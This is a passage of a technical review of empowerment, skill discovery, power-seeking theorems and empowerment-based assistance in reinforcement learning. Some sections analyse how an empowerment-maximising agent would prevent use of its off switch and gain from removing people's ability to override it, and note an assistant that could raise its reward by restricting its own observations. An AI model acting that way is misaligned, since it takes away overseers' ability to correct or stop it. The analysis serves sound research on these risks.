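On the nine squares, there are six shortest routes from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. If six skills take one route each, the mutual information between path and skill is ln 6, or 1.79 nats, the maximum for six skills. But every route ends in the top-right corner after four moves, so the robot succeeds on one goal in nine whichever skill it uses. Its goal sensitivity is therefore zero, and no rule for choosing skills can raise its success rate.

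If the robot only has to visit the goal within four moves, it can reach eight of the nine goals by choosing the right skill from the same six, because every square except the starting one lies on at least one of the routes. The skills are equally diverse in both cases, so whether they help depends on how success is scored.

### Skills that no goal uses

Training usually samples all skills equally often, but the goals at test time may require some skills more often than others. Suppose four skills always end in four different states, so the final state gives ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of information about the skill during training. If seven out of ten goals require the first skill and each of the other skills is required for one goal, this information falls to 0.94 nats at test time. Adding a fifth skill that no goal requires would raise the training objective to 1.61 nats without changing what the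 agent can do on the task.

Modirshanechi and colleagues measure the mismatch with δ, the total variation distance between the two mixes of skills. This is the share of probability that would have to move to make them equal, which is 0.45 in the example with four skills. They prove that the gap in information is at most

$$h(\delta)+\delta\ln\big(M^2(M-1)\big)$$

where M is the number of possible outcomes and there are no more skills than outcomes. The gap is zero if every skill serves the same number of equally likely goals. Otherwise the bound weakens quickly. With ten outcomes, a δ of 0.1 already allows a gap of 1.0 nats, and at 0.45 the bound exceeds the 2.30 nats that are possible at all. It is more useful as a reason to check how often each skill gets used than as a prediction of performance.

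Having too few skills also limits an agent's success. Each skill's probabilities of ending in the various states add up to 1, so an agent with five skills and ten goal states can average at most a 50% chance of being in the goal state at an exact time, however distinct the skills are.

### How far the answer extends

According to the theory, diverse skills help an agent reach goals if the skills differ in what the task scores, if the agent picks the right skill for each goal, and if it uses the skills fairly evenly across goals. The result applies to goals, not arbitrary rewards, and Modirshanechi and colleagues ran no experiments.

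Modirshanechi and colleagues' main proofs assume finite numbers of states, actions and skills, with every state equally likely to be the goal. If some goals are more likely, the most sensitive policy can fall short of the best one under persistent goals or exact timing, by at most the difference between the highest and lowest goal probabilities. The upper bound on information then requires a stronger kind of consistency, which choosing the best skill for each goal no longer guarantees. They expect their account of goal-reaching as control to extend to continuous spaces, but consider the link to skill learning harder to extend.

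The theory also counts near misses as failures. Four skills that end in the corners of the nine squares reach four of the nine goals at an exact time, and so do four skills that end near the start. The theory therefore can't explain why METRA's far-reaching skills are more useful than DIAYN's, and it doesn't show that training will find a good set of skills.

Another assumption is that a goal specifies the whole state. Real goals often specify only part of it. For example, a goal might specify a robot's position but not the angles of its joints. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest measuring skill diversity only in the variables that matter for the goal, as the centre-of-mass version of DIAYN did for the ant.

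In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a change that made a simulated humanoid's skills easier to recognise also made them worse at matching target velocities. They adapted hindsight experience replay to DIAYN by relabelling each episode with a skill that the discriminator inferred from its final state. With 1,000 skills, this raised the discriminator's accuracy from 10% to 76%. They then took 294 target states from policies trained to move at set velocities, let the discriminator choose a skill for each target, and compared the humanoid's velocity with the target velocity. Relabelling raised the average squared error from 0.33 to 1.57. On the half-cheetah, it improved both measures. The paper's learning curves average only three runs, so the individual figures may be noisy, but the humanoid result is plausible because the discriminator could tell skills apart by anything in the state, while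 the test scored only velocity. The experiment did not test whether another skill would have matched each target better.

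## Does empowerment prepare an agent for rewards it has not seen?

The results on goal-reaching apply when success means being in one particular state. A general reward can give every state its own value, so the best policy may have to trade one outcome off against another. In skill discovery, an agent prepares for such rewards by learning a set of skills and choosing among them when the reward arrives. An agent that maximises potential empowerment instead tries to reach a state from which it could do well under many rewards.

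### A skill that the best set leaves out

The most informative skills are at vertices of the occupancy polytope, so each is the best policy for some reward. But Eysenbach and colleagues show that, in general, some rewards have a best policy that isn't among the skills.

Suppose a robot in a hallway can reliably enter the left room or the right room. It also has two routes to a far room. The short route gets there 80% of the time and otherwise ends in the left or right room, 10% of the time each. The careful route gets there 60% of the time and otherwise ends in the left room. The robot stays in whichever room it reaches, and its reward depends only on that room.

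The robot's skills carry the most information when it chooses to enter the left room 38.5% of the time, the right room 38.5% and take the short route 23%. Each of these skills is 0.896 nats from their average. The careful route is only 0.702 nats away, so it gets a probability of zero. If the far room is worth 1 point, the left room 0 and the right room, which contains a pit, −10, the careful route earns 0.6 on average and the short route −0.2. With its learned skills, the robot can do no better than enter the left room and earn nothing.

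This problem grows with the size of the environment. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best set has at most as many distinct skills as there are states, unless additional vertices happen to lie at exactly the same distance from the centre. The centre has |S| − 1 free parameters, because its |S| probabilities add up to 1, and the radius adds one more. Each skill in use must lie one radius from the centre, which gives one equation. |S| skills therefore fix the centre and the radius, and another vertex could lie at the same distance only by coincidence. The 5 × 5 grid has up to 3 × 10¹⁷ vertices but can have at most 25 distinct skills, so giving z more than 25 values only produces duplicates.

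Two obvious fixes also fail. In one example, measuring information about both states and actions, instead of states alone, still found only three of the six vertices. Training a separate policy to repeat each possible transition missed the best policy for a reward function that gave the same reward in two states. Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm that finds every vertex.

### Starting from the average

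The skills may still be useful as a starting point for further learning. Eysenbach and colleagues measure this with regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. They let the agent begin with an occupancy q and change it to p after it learns the reward, at a cost equal to the divergence of p from q. An adversary chooses the reward r to make the total as large as possible:

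$$\min_{q}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{p}\Big[\underbrace{\max_{p'}\mathbb{E}_{p'}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]}_{\text{regret}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\Big]=\max I(Z;S_+)$$

The best starting occupancy, q, is the average occupancy of the most informative skills. For any reward, the agent can move from q to the best policy, which leaves no regret and incurs a penalty of at most the radius. The adversary can choose a reward steep enough that the agent cannot achieve a lower total of regret and penalty, so the best q is the centre of the polytope.

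In the hallway, the average occupancy is 41% for the left room, 41% for the right and 18% for the far room, and the worst-case penalty is 0.90 nats. It would be 1.10 nats for a robot that started by visiting the three rooms equally often. The careful route is missing from the skills, but that matters less here because the robot can adapt towards it instead of having to find it in the set.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe this model of adaptation as idealised. It is equivalent to one exact step of natural gradient descent, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes a distribution, here the distribution of visited states. A real agent can change that distribution only indirectly, by changing the parameters of its policy, and it has to explore to find out what the change does. The theorem also doesn't cover the usual practice of fine-tuning the single best skill, as in the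 DIAYN experiments.

This criterion also cannot be used to decide where an agent should go. Its worst-case value, where lower is better, equals the mutual information, so it is higher in states with more empowerment. It is zero in a dead end, because there is nothing to adapt to. Justifying the pursuit of empowerment requires a measure of how much reward the agent can earn.

### A guarantee for random rewards

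Ji and colleagues supplied one in October 2026. In their setting, the agent learns its skills first, the environment then draws a random reward, and the agent uses whichever skill earns the most. They assume that it can identify this skill, so the result leaves out the cost of trying skills to find the best one. Let J be the average reward at the random stopping time. If the number of states is finite and each state's reward is an independent normal variable with mean zero and variance 1/b(s), then

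$$J(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z \mathbb{E}[r(S_+)\mid s_0,z]\Big]\;\ge\;\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx 0.8$$

Here b is a reference distribution over states, usually uniform. The guaranteed reward is about half the mutual information in nats. An agent with only one skill would earn zero on average, so J measures how much the agent gains from being able to choose among skills.

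The variance 1/b(s) keeps the result from depending on how finely a designer divides the map. If the designer split every room in half and gave each half a separate reward with the same variance as before, the rewards would partly cancel and average returns would vary less. Doubling the variance of each half's reward corrects this.

The proof has three steps:

1. The best skill earns at least as much as any particular skill and at least as much as the average of all the skills. J is therefore at least the expected value of the larger of these two. Both average zero over rewards, so this equals half the expected size of the gap between them.

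2. The gap is a normal variable, whose spread depends on how far the skill's occupancy lies from the average occupancy. This gives a lower bound on J in terms of distance.

3. A standard inequality between measures of divergence shows that skills can't carry much information if their occupancies all lie close to the average. More information therefore implies a greater distance, and so a higher J.

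Suppose four skills each lead with certainty to a different end state, and only the end states count. The mutual information between skills and end states is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so the guaranteed reward is about 0.69. With four equally weighted end states, each reward has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of four independent standard normal draws averages 1.03, so the agent earns about 2.06 on average, roughly three times the guaranteed reward.

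With 100 ends, the bound guarantees 2.3, while the true value is about 25. The first step of the proof compares one skill with the average, which leaves out most of the benefit of having many skills to choose from. In experiments with small environments, Ji and colleagues also found that the bound loosens as skills are added and tightens as the agent controls each outcome more reliably.

### Why the guarantee can't rank states

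Seeking empowerment prepares an agent for rewards it has not seen only if states with more empowerment are better places to wait for a reward, which is not always true. Knowing that a state guarantees some minimum reward is not enough.

From state A, an agent can reach either of two end states with certainty. From state B, it can aim for any of three end states, reaching its target with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Empowerment at A is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Empowerment at B is ln 3 minus the uncertainty that remains once the target is known, which is 1.099 − 0.639 = 0.460 nats. An empowerment-maximising agent therefore prefers A.

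Now suppose the reward at each end is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. From A, the agent takes the better of two rewards, which averages 0.564. From B, each skill's expected reward is 0.8 times the reward at its target plus 0.1 times each of the other two. This equals 0.1 times the sum of all three rewards, which averages zero, plus 0.7 times the reward at the target. The best of three rewards averages 0.846, so the agent averages 0.7 × 0.846 = 0.592 from B, which is more than it averages from A.

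At B, misses cut the expected reward by 30% compared with perfect aim, because reward is proportional to probability. They cut the information more, by 58%, because an observer who sees the final state can no longer be sure of the target.

Ji and colleagues make the same point with a slightly less accurate agent, which hits its target with probability 23/30. They also give the three-end case a higher reward variance than the two-end case, because each has its own reference distribution. If both states belonged to one environment, they would share a reference distribution, and the two-end state would do slightly better, at 0.564 against 0.550. With a hit rate of 0.8, the three-end state, B, does better even when the variances are equal, so the ranking fails even without the difference in variance.

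### When rewards follow a pattern

The theorem also assumes that each state has its own independent reward, but in a continuous space, nearby places usually have similar rewards. Suppose γ = 0.9 and 1,000 skills each lead to a different point within a centimetre of one spot. They carry 0.9 × log₂ 1000, or about 9 bits. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the skills' expected rewards differ by at most 0.018. Two skills that lead to points 10 metres apart carry only 0.9 bits, but their expected rewards can differ by 9.

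Ji and colleagues prove that, with enough skills in a small enough region, empowerment is unlimited while the benefit of choosing among the skills is arbitrarily close to zero. Adding noise to the agent's actions, as Garg and colleagues did, keeps empowerment finite. But as with DIAYN's skills, the distance between the skills' end states stops affecting empowerment once those states are easy to tell apart.

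The guarantee also fails if the reward depends on variables that the agent doesn't choose to control. Suppose a robot must commit to one of two rooms. The first has a panel of ten switches, which has 1,024 possible settings and so offers 10 bits of empowerment. The second has a lever that opens or closes a valve, which offers 1 bit. A robot that maximises empowerment would choose the room with the switches, but if the future reward depends only on the valve, nothing it does there will affect the reward.

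If rewards vary more in some directions than others, the lower bound is proportional to the standard deviation in the least variable direction. For the panel, rewards don't vary at all in some directions, so the bound is zero and guarantees no benefit. Ji and colleagues construct cases where there is no benefit, however much information there is, even when the total variance of the reward stays fixed.

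A designer can avoid this by counting only the variables likely to matter, as in the centre-of-mass version of DIAYN, but this requires knowledge of the future tasks.

### Is the AI Empowerment Hypothesis true?

Salge and colleagues hypothesise that empowerment gives an agent a task-independent motivation, and that the resulting behaviour helps with a range of goals. The first part is true by definition, apart from the choices of horizon and state variables. Ji and colleagues conclude that the second part isn't generally true for current formulations of empowerment.

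In a finite environment with independent rewards, having some empowerment seems to guarantee some ability to benefit from a reward that arrives later. But the hypothesis is meant to justify moving from one state to another, so how empowerment ranks the states matters more than whether each state guarantees some minimum ability to benefit.

Ranking states by empowerment correctly ranks them by expected reward in one important case. If the agent can reach each of N outcomes with certainty, and the outcomes have independent rewards from the same distribution, its empowerment is log N and its expected reward is the average value of the best of N draws. Both rise with N. Small grids without randomness are close to this case, so success there is weak evidence that empowerment will work in noisy or continuous environments.

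### Why many goals favour open options

A separate line of research starts with agents that do have a reward and asks how often keeping options open is the best way to earn it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the average value of the best policy from there over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[V^*_r(s)-r(s)\big]$$

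V\* is the highest achievable return under reward r. Subtracting r(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can choose between two dead ends has a power of 2/3.

Their theorems don't require a particular distribution of rewards. They apply to the rearrangements of any reward function, in which the same values are assigned to different states. Suppose an agent's reward depends only on where it ends up. Turning left leads to one end state, and turning right leads to a choice of two. For any three different values, the highest is on the right in two-thirds of the possible arrangements, so turning right is optimal in most of them.

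Turner and colleagues generalise this to cases where the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, with different states in the same roles. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, they show more broadly that optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of possible final states. Shutdown is typically a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal for most rewards. In *Pac-Man*, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities, so survival is optimal for most rewards, even though most rewards don't resemble the game's score.

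Power and empowerment often rank states the same way. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) treats them as two ways of turning the same set of achievable occupancies into a number. If one state's set contains another's, both measures rank the state with the larger set at least as high. They can disagree only when neither set contains the other, as with states A and B. With rewards between 0 and 1, A has a power of 0.667 and B has 0.675, but A has higher empowerment.

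### What the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues prove results about optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes, but trained agents are rarely optimal. Their method also counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, although designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

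Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, summarises Thorstad's view as being that the theorems don't strongly support worries about catastrophic risk from AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) identifies a gap in the wider argument. Showing that power would help with a goal doesn't show that an agent will pursue power, because agents have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the others. A catastrophe would require an agent that is willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goal.

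Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim. He considers an agent with random preferences over final outcomes that must choose between two positions, each offering a set of probability distributions over those outcomes. The agent will more likely than not choose a position that offers everything the other does and more, and will almost certainly choose it if it extends the possibilities in every direction. Survival fits this pattern because a living agent could usually produce the same outcome as its own death by doing nothing.

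The argument is weaker when a choice closes off some possibilities while opening others, as real choices usually do. Suppose one option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent prefers the second option only if it likes outcome 2 better than outcome 1, which is true half the time. This holds even though the second option seems to give more power, since it contains a copy of the first with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus one more possibility. The extra possibility helps only agents that would have chosen the second option anyway.

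Tarsney proves that if power is defined so that most goals favour having more of it, then some pairs of options can't be ranked by power. He expects the theorems to predict behaviour better when an agent has a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

### When control is the goal

The dispute is about whether agents with other goals would seek power as a means. An agent that maximises its own potential empowerment seeks power as its goal, so its pursuit of power doesn't depend on first finding power useful for something else. It also has no other goals to weigh against power unless a designer adds them.

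An agent's incentive to avoid shutdown depends on its objective. An agent with an unknown reward would tend to avoid shutdown across the rewards it might have. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of its potential empowerment avoids permanent shutdown as it avoids death, because either removes all its control. If its model includes the off switch and it can prevent the switch from being used, its optimal policy does so. A skill-learning agent that starts from a fixed state might instead learn to switch itself off as one of its skills, because shutdown is another outcome that an observer can recognise.

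Empowerment also assigns every state a number, so the agent has a preference even where Tarsney's results give no ranking. This makes the agent easier to predict than one with unknown goals, but there is no general reason to think most goals would favour the choice it makes.

Whether such an agent would take control away from people depends on the environment and on which variables count towards its score. If people can override its actions, they may make its results less predictable or put some states out of reach, and removing that influence would then raise its empowerment. Turner and colleagues say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers others. They also cite experiments in which agents that minimised a human player's empowerment became adversarial, while agents that maximised it became helpful.

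## How can an assistant help a person without knowing the person's goal?

An assistant can apply the empowerment measure to a person and try to increase that person's control. If it maximised its own empowerment instead, it might take control away from people. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who wants to get down a corridor blocked by heavy objects. A robot that knows where the person is going can carry them there. If it doesn't know, it can still move the objects aside, which helps the person get anywhere the corridor leads.

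### Guessing the goal

Most research on assistance relies on goal inference, in which the assistant estimates what the person wants and then acts to bring it about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized the problem in 2016 as the assistance game. The person and the assistant work towards the same reward function, but only the person knows its parameters, so the assistant has to learn them from what the person does.

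Suppose the corridor has an office at the left end and a kitchen at the right end, and the assistant starts by treating them as equally likely goals. It also assumes that people step towards their goal 80% of the time. After the person takes one step to the right, the assistant assigns the kitchen a probability of 80%, and after two it assigns 94%. If the person is actually going to a storeroom on the right that isn't on the assistant's list of goals, the same steps raise the kitchen's probability just as much, because the assistant can divide probability only between the office and the kitchen.

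The assistant's model of how people act can also be wrong. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that assistance games require that a true utility function exists and can be identified. They also criticize empowerment for ignoring the limits of people's rationality and whether people attain their goals.

Du and colleagues contrast the two approaches in a building where a robot operates four doors. The person is heading for door C, but a robot that tries to infer the goal mistakenly picks door B and opens only that one. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening door A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

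### Precursors in games and robotics

The idea of raising someone else's empowerment appeared earlier in game design. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton proposed coupled empowerment maximisation in 2016 for computer-controlled companions that support a player. The companion's score combines its own empowerment, the player's empowerment, and a measure of how much the companion's actions influence the player's future.

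Salge and Polani made a similar proposal for robots in 2017, as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws, which tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes their proposal as needing no language and combining three heuristics based on empowerment, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high. They also considered influence in the other direction, with the robot preserving the person's influence over it. Du and colleagues describe both proposals as conceptual, and believe their own work was the first to use the idea successfully with real people.

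### Adding a person's empowerment to the reward

Their method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), trains the assistant by ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra term in the reward:

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here s_a is the assistant's state and s_h is the person's. The original reward covers anything unrelated to the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions. The second term is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, weighted by the constant c_emp. The assistant treats the person's movements as part of how the environment changes, with no model of what the person wants or how they choose their actions.

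On a small grid, the assistant can estimate empowerment by simulating 1,000 trajectories and counting the different end states. Counting doesn't work in a continuous space, and better estimates are too slow for an assistant that has to learn while a person is playing. So Du and colleagues have the assistant simulate a few random trajectories from the current state, write each final state as a list of numbers, and use the variance of those lists as a proxy for empowerment.

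Variance and empowerment can rank situations differently. If a person can choose to end up 1 metre to the left or right, the two outcomes carry 1 bit and have a variance of 1. At 10 metres to either side, they still carry 1 bit, but their variance is 100. Four outcomes, 1 and 2 metres to either side, carry 2 bits but have a variance of only 2.5. The proxy would therefore rank two distant outcomes above four nearby ones. Like counting, it also scores random variation as if the person controlled it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise that is weak and the same everywhere. On a pendulum, the proxy was highest at the upright position, as real empowerment is.

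### A person boxed in

In the first experiment, a simulated person walks straight towards a goal on a grid but is hemmed in by blocks too heavy for the person to move. The assistant can shift a block to any free neighbouring square. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. Du and colleagues compared AvE with an assistant that keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after every move. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't arrived within 1,000 steps.

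| Assistant | Centre of grid, four blocks | Corner, two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (2.57 steps) | 100% (4.35 steps) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |
| Variance proxy | 100% (6.71) | 99% (8.79) |
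| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.1) |

Goal inference always works and is faster than empowerment when its list of goals is short and correct, but when the list is wrong or long, it fails about half the time if the person is in the centre. The step counts exclude failed trials, so the 2.27 steps for the long list cover only the half of trials that succeeded.

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the person's true goal. The person walked up to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so the block stayed there until time ran out. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would move the block away because the block restricts the person. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods.

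The failures are partly due to the particular form of goal inference. Even when every square is a candidate, so that the true goal is included, the assistant blocks it half the time. A more careful assistant could avoid putting a block on any square that might be the goal, or treat someone waiting beside a block as evidence that they want what is under it. The experiment is good evidence that committing to an uncertain guess can do harm, but weaker evidence against assistants that take their own uncertainty into account.

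### Landing with a copilot

In the second experiment, the person and the assistant controlled the same machine, an arrangement called shared autonomy. The machine was the simulated craft in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land at a site marked by two flags. Most people find it extremely difficult. The assistant, called the copilot, receives each of the player's commands. As in earlier work by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, it replaces a command only when it estimates that the command is worse than the best available one by more than a set margin.

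The copilot can't see the flags, but its training reward depends on landing between them. It stores the player's last 20 commands, so it can learn to infer the landing site from them. Du and colleagues trained one copilot with this reward alone and another with the reward plus a bonus of 0.001 times the variance of the craft's final position over 10 random simulated trajectories. The experiment therefore tests empowerment as an addition to implicit goal inference, whereas on the grid empowerment was an alternative to goal inference.

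The first tests used simulated pilots. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of games when flying alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot that had the bonus. Both copilots greatly helped a slow pilot that repeated its previous action 85% of the time, but the bonus made almost no difference (38.4% without it, 37.3% with it).

Twenty people then played 25 practice games each, followed by 50 games with each copilot, which kept learning during these games. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants how the copilots differed. On average, participants landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the bonus, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001).

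Whether the participants felt more in control is less clear. On a seven-point scale, they rated the statement that they had sufficient control of the craft 4.7 on average when the copilot had the bonus and 3.6 when it didn't. Taken alone, this difference has a p-value of 0.025, but the survey compared the copilots on seven statements, and seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive 30% of the time. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by seven, which gives 0.175, too high to count as a reliable difference. After correction, the only reliable difference was on the statement that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55, corrected p = 0.007).

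Participants' comments help explain the mixed result. The copilot with the bonus kept the craft slow and steady but gave the player less control over the side thrusters. Most players could manage with less control because a steadier craft is easier to guide. When the bonus had a larger weight, however, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, and sometimes it prevented the player from landing.

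The bonus encourages hovering because a craft in the air can still drift to many places. A craft on the ground has almost nowhere left to go, so landing reduces the bonus. The bonus is also computed from random trajectories of the shared craft, so it measures where the craft could go regardless of who is steering. A copilot can therefore keep the bonus high while ignoring the player. The person has influence only through the rule about when to override and the reward for landing.

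### Measuring the influence of what a person does

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers, Ellis and colleagues, uses the person's actual behaviour instead of random trajectories. Their method is Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). It measures how much information the person's current action carries about a later state, drawn at a random stopping time as in the occupancy version of empowerment:

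$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, I(A^H_t;S_+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here π_H is the person's policy, π_R is the assistant's, and A^H is the person's action. This is a form of effective empowerment in which a single action replaces a skill. Because the formula sums information over time, the assistant may spend several steps clearing a path before the person gains anything.

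Suppose a person stands between two blocked doors. Whatever they do, they stay where they are, so their action carries no information about the future. The assistant then clears both doors, and the person goes through one and stays on the other side. With γ = 0.9, their action carries 0.9 bits if they choose each door with equal probability, and 0.65 bits if they go left 80% of the time.

ESR uses effective empowerment, which has the advantage that the assistant gains nothing from providing options the person never uses. This is why Myers and colleagues say that ESR helps people reach the states they want instead of all states. But the assistant also gains nothing from helping someone whose next move is completely predictable from the state. For example, if the person always goes left, their action carries no information, even though they couldn't have gone anywhere without help. ESR therefore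 needs some variety in what the person does, either because their goals vary from one occasion to another or because they sometimes make mistakes.

### Three representations and a reward

Calculating this information directly would require the probability of every later state, which is impractical when the state is an image. ESR instead trains networks to produce three representations, each of which is a list of numbers:

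- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents what is likely to follow from the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, a_R) represents what is likely to follow when the person's action is unknown.
- ψ(s₊) represents a later state.

Two InfoNCE losses train the networks. One matches φ to the ψ of the state that actually followed, and the other does the same for φ′. Each loss also trains the networks to do the reverse, picking out the right starting situation for a given later state.

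After ideal training, each inner product is the logarithm of how much more likely the later state is in this situation than in general, plus a constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the general probability and leaves a reward for the assistant:

$$r=\big(\phi(s,a_R,a_H)-\phi'(s,a_R)\big)^{\top}\psi(s_+)\approx\ln\frac{p(s_+\mid s,a_R,a_H)}{p(s_+\mid s,a_R)}+\text{constant}$$

With both doors clear and γ = 0.9, the right-hand room has a 45% chance of being the later state before the person moves, and a 90% chance once they step right. If it is the later state, the reward is ln 2 (0.69 nats), apart from the constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best as long as every episode has the same length.

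The assistant collects experience with the person, updates the representations, and trains its policy on this reward with SAC, the algorithm that DIAYN also uses. It needs to see the person's actions, but it doesn't need a model of the environment or of the person's reward. It learns by trial and error while interacting with the person. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations may increase its reward by doing so, without helping anyone.

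On the grid, an assistant that maximised only the immediate reward did far worse than one that also considered future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9. Including the assistant's own action in the representations also helped, particularly when there were many blocks, perhaps because it reduced uncertainty about what would happen next.

### Results with simulated partners

Myers and colleagues first compared ESR and AvE on the AvE grid with its original two blocks. The two methods ended with similar rewards, although ESR learned more slowly. The researchers then made the task harder by adding blocks, up to ten. As the number of blocks increased, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Goal inference and a method that infers a reward function also failed on all but the easiest version.

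They then moved to *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game in which the assistant sees an image of the kitchen. Its partner was a simulated person trained by imitation. The scores are the average rewards in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
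| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most useful baseline for judging these results. It did better than AvE in all three kitchens, much better than reward inference in the Cramped Room, and about as well as reward inference in the other two. So ESR's eighteenfold lead over AvE in the Cramped Room mostly reflects how badly AvE did there. ESR still outperformed the random assistant by 21% to 40%.

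These scores are weak evidence of how well goal inference could work in the game. An assistant that infers rewards and does worse than chance has probably inferred them badly or got in its partner's way, and a better implementation might avoid both problems. A more specific explanation for AvE's score is that a few random trajectories rarely produce a useful sequence of cooking steps, so the variance of their final states is a poor measure of what the partner can achieve.

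In one Coordination Ring game, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added a second onion to it, although another pot was nearly full. An assistant trained only to finish the next dish might have filled the other pot. Adding to the partner's pot gives the partner's action more influence over what happens next, which ESR rewards.

### Does the theory explain why it helps?

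Myers and colleagues interpret their objective geometrically. Each action the person could take leads to a different occupancy, and these occupancies form the corners of a shape, as they did for an agent's own skills. The paper equates the mutual information with the distance from the average occupancy to the furthest corner, so a larger score would mean a larger shape.

This is generally incorrect, because mutual information is the average divergence, not the largest. Suppose a person enters the left room 80% of the time and the right room 20% of the time, and ignore the chance of stopping before they move. The occupancy for going left diverges from the average occupancy by 0.32 bits, and the occupancy for going right diverges by 2.32 bits. The mutual information is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits, less than a third of the larger divergence.

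The average equals the maximum only when a person chooses actions in the proportions that achieve capacity, and people who act to get what they want have no reason to do that. The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm, which estimates the average. But it means that an assistant can raise its score without enlarging the set of reachable futures, for example if the person starts to use the right-hand room more often.

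The paper also contains a theorem that connects the objective to reward. For a discount factor close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}_\gamma(\pi_H)$$

where J is the person's average return over the rewards they might have. If this holds, an assistant that achieves high effective empowerment guarantees the person some minimum return. The theorem rests on assumptions about three things:

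- *Rationality.* The person chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the expected return after that action. A larger β means that the person picks better actions more reliably.
- *Possible rewards.* The person's reward is equally likely to be any division of a fixed total among the states, on a scale that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ.
- *Reachability.* Some combination of policies gives every state a positive probability.

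The difficulty arises as γ approaches 1, because the later state is then typically very far in the future. If people can keep moving between all the states, what they do now hardly affects where they end up that much later. The proof itself uses this fact.

Suppose a person can move freely between two rooms and, at every step, chooses either one with equal probability. The whole discounted sum is then about 0.05 nats at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches zero as γ approaches 1. The person's preferences also weaken. At γ = 0.99, the rewards of the two rooms differ by at most 0.01, so a person with β = 1 picks the better room no more than 50.25% of the time.

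Whether the inequality holds here depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The paper describes the rewards as having a mean of zero. Nearly random choices then earn almost nothing, so the right-hand side is about 0.0003. The left-hand side is about 0.07, so the inequality fails. Shifting the rewards so that none is negative raises the right-hand side to about 0.18, and the inequality holds, but it would also hold for someone who chose rooms by tossing a coin. The proof compares the limits of the two sides, and when both limits are zero, this doesn't show which side is larger at any γ below 1.

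The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect ESR to help people, so the case for the method depends on its experiments. The later bound by Ji and colleagues doesn't require γ to approach 1, but it applies to an agent choosing among its own skills and can't be used to rank states.

### Later tests and real operators

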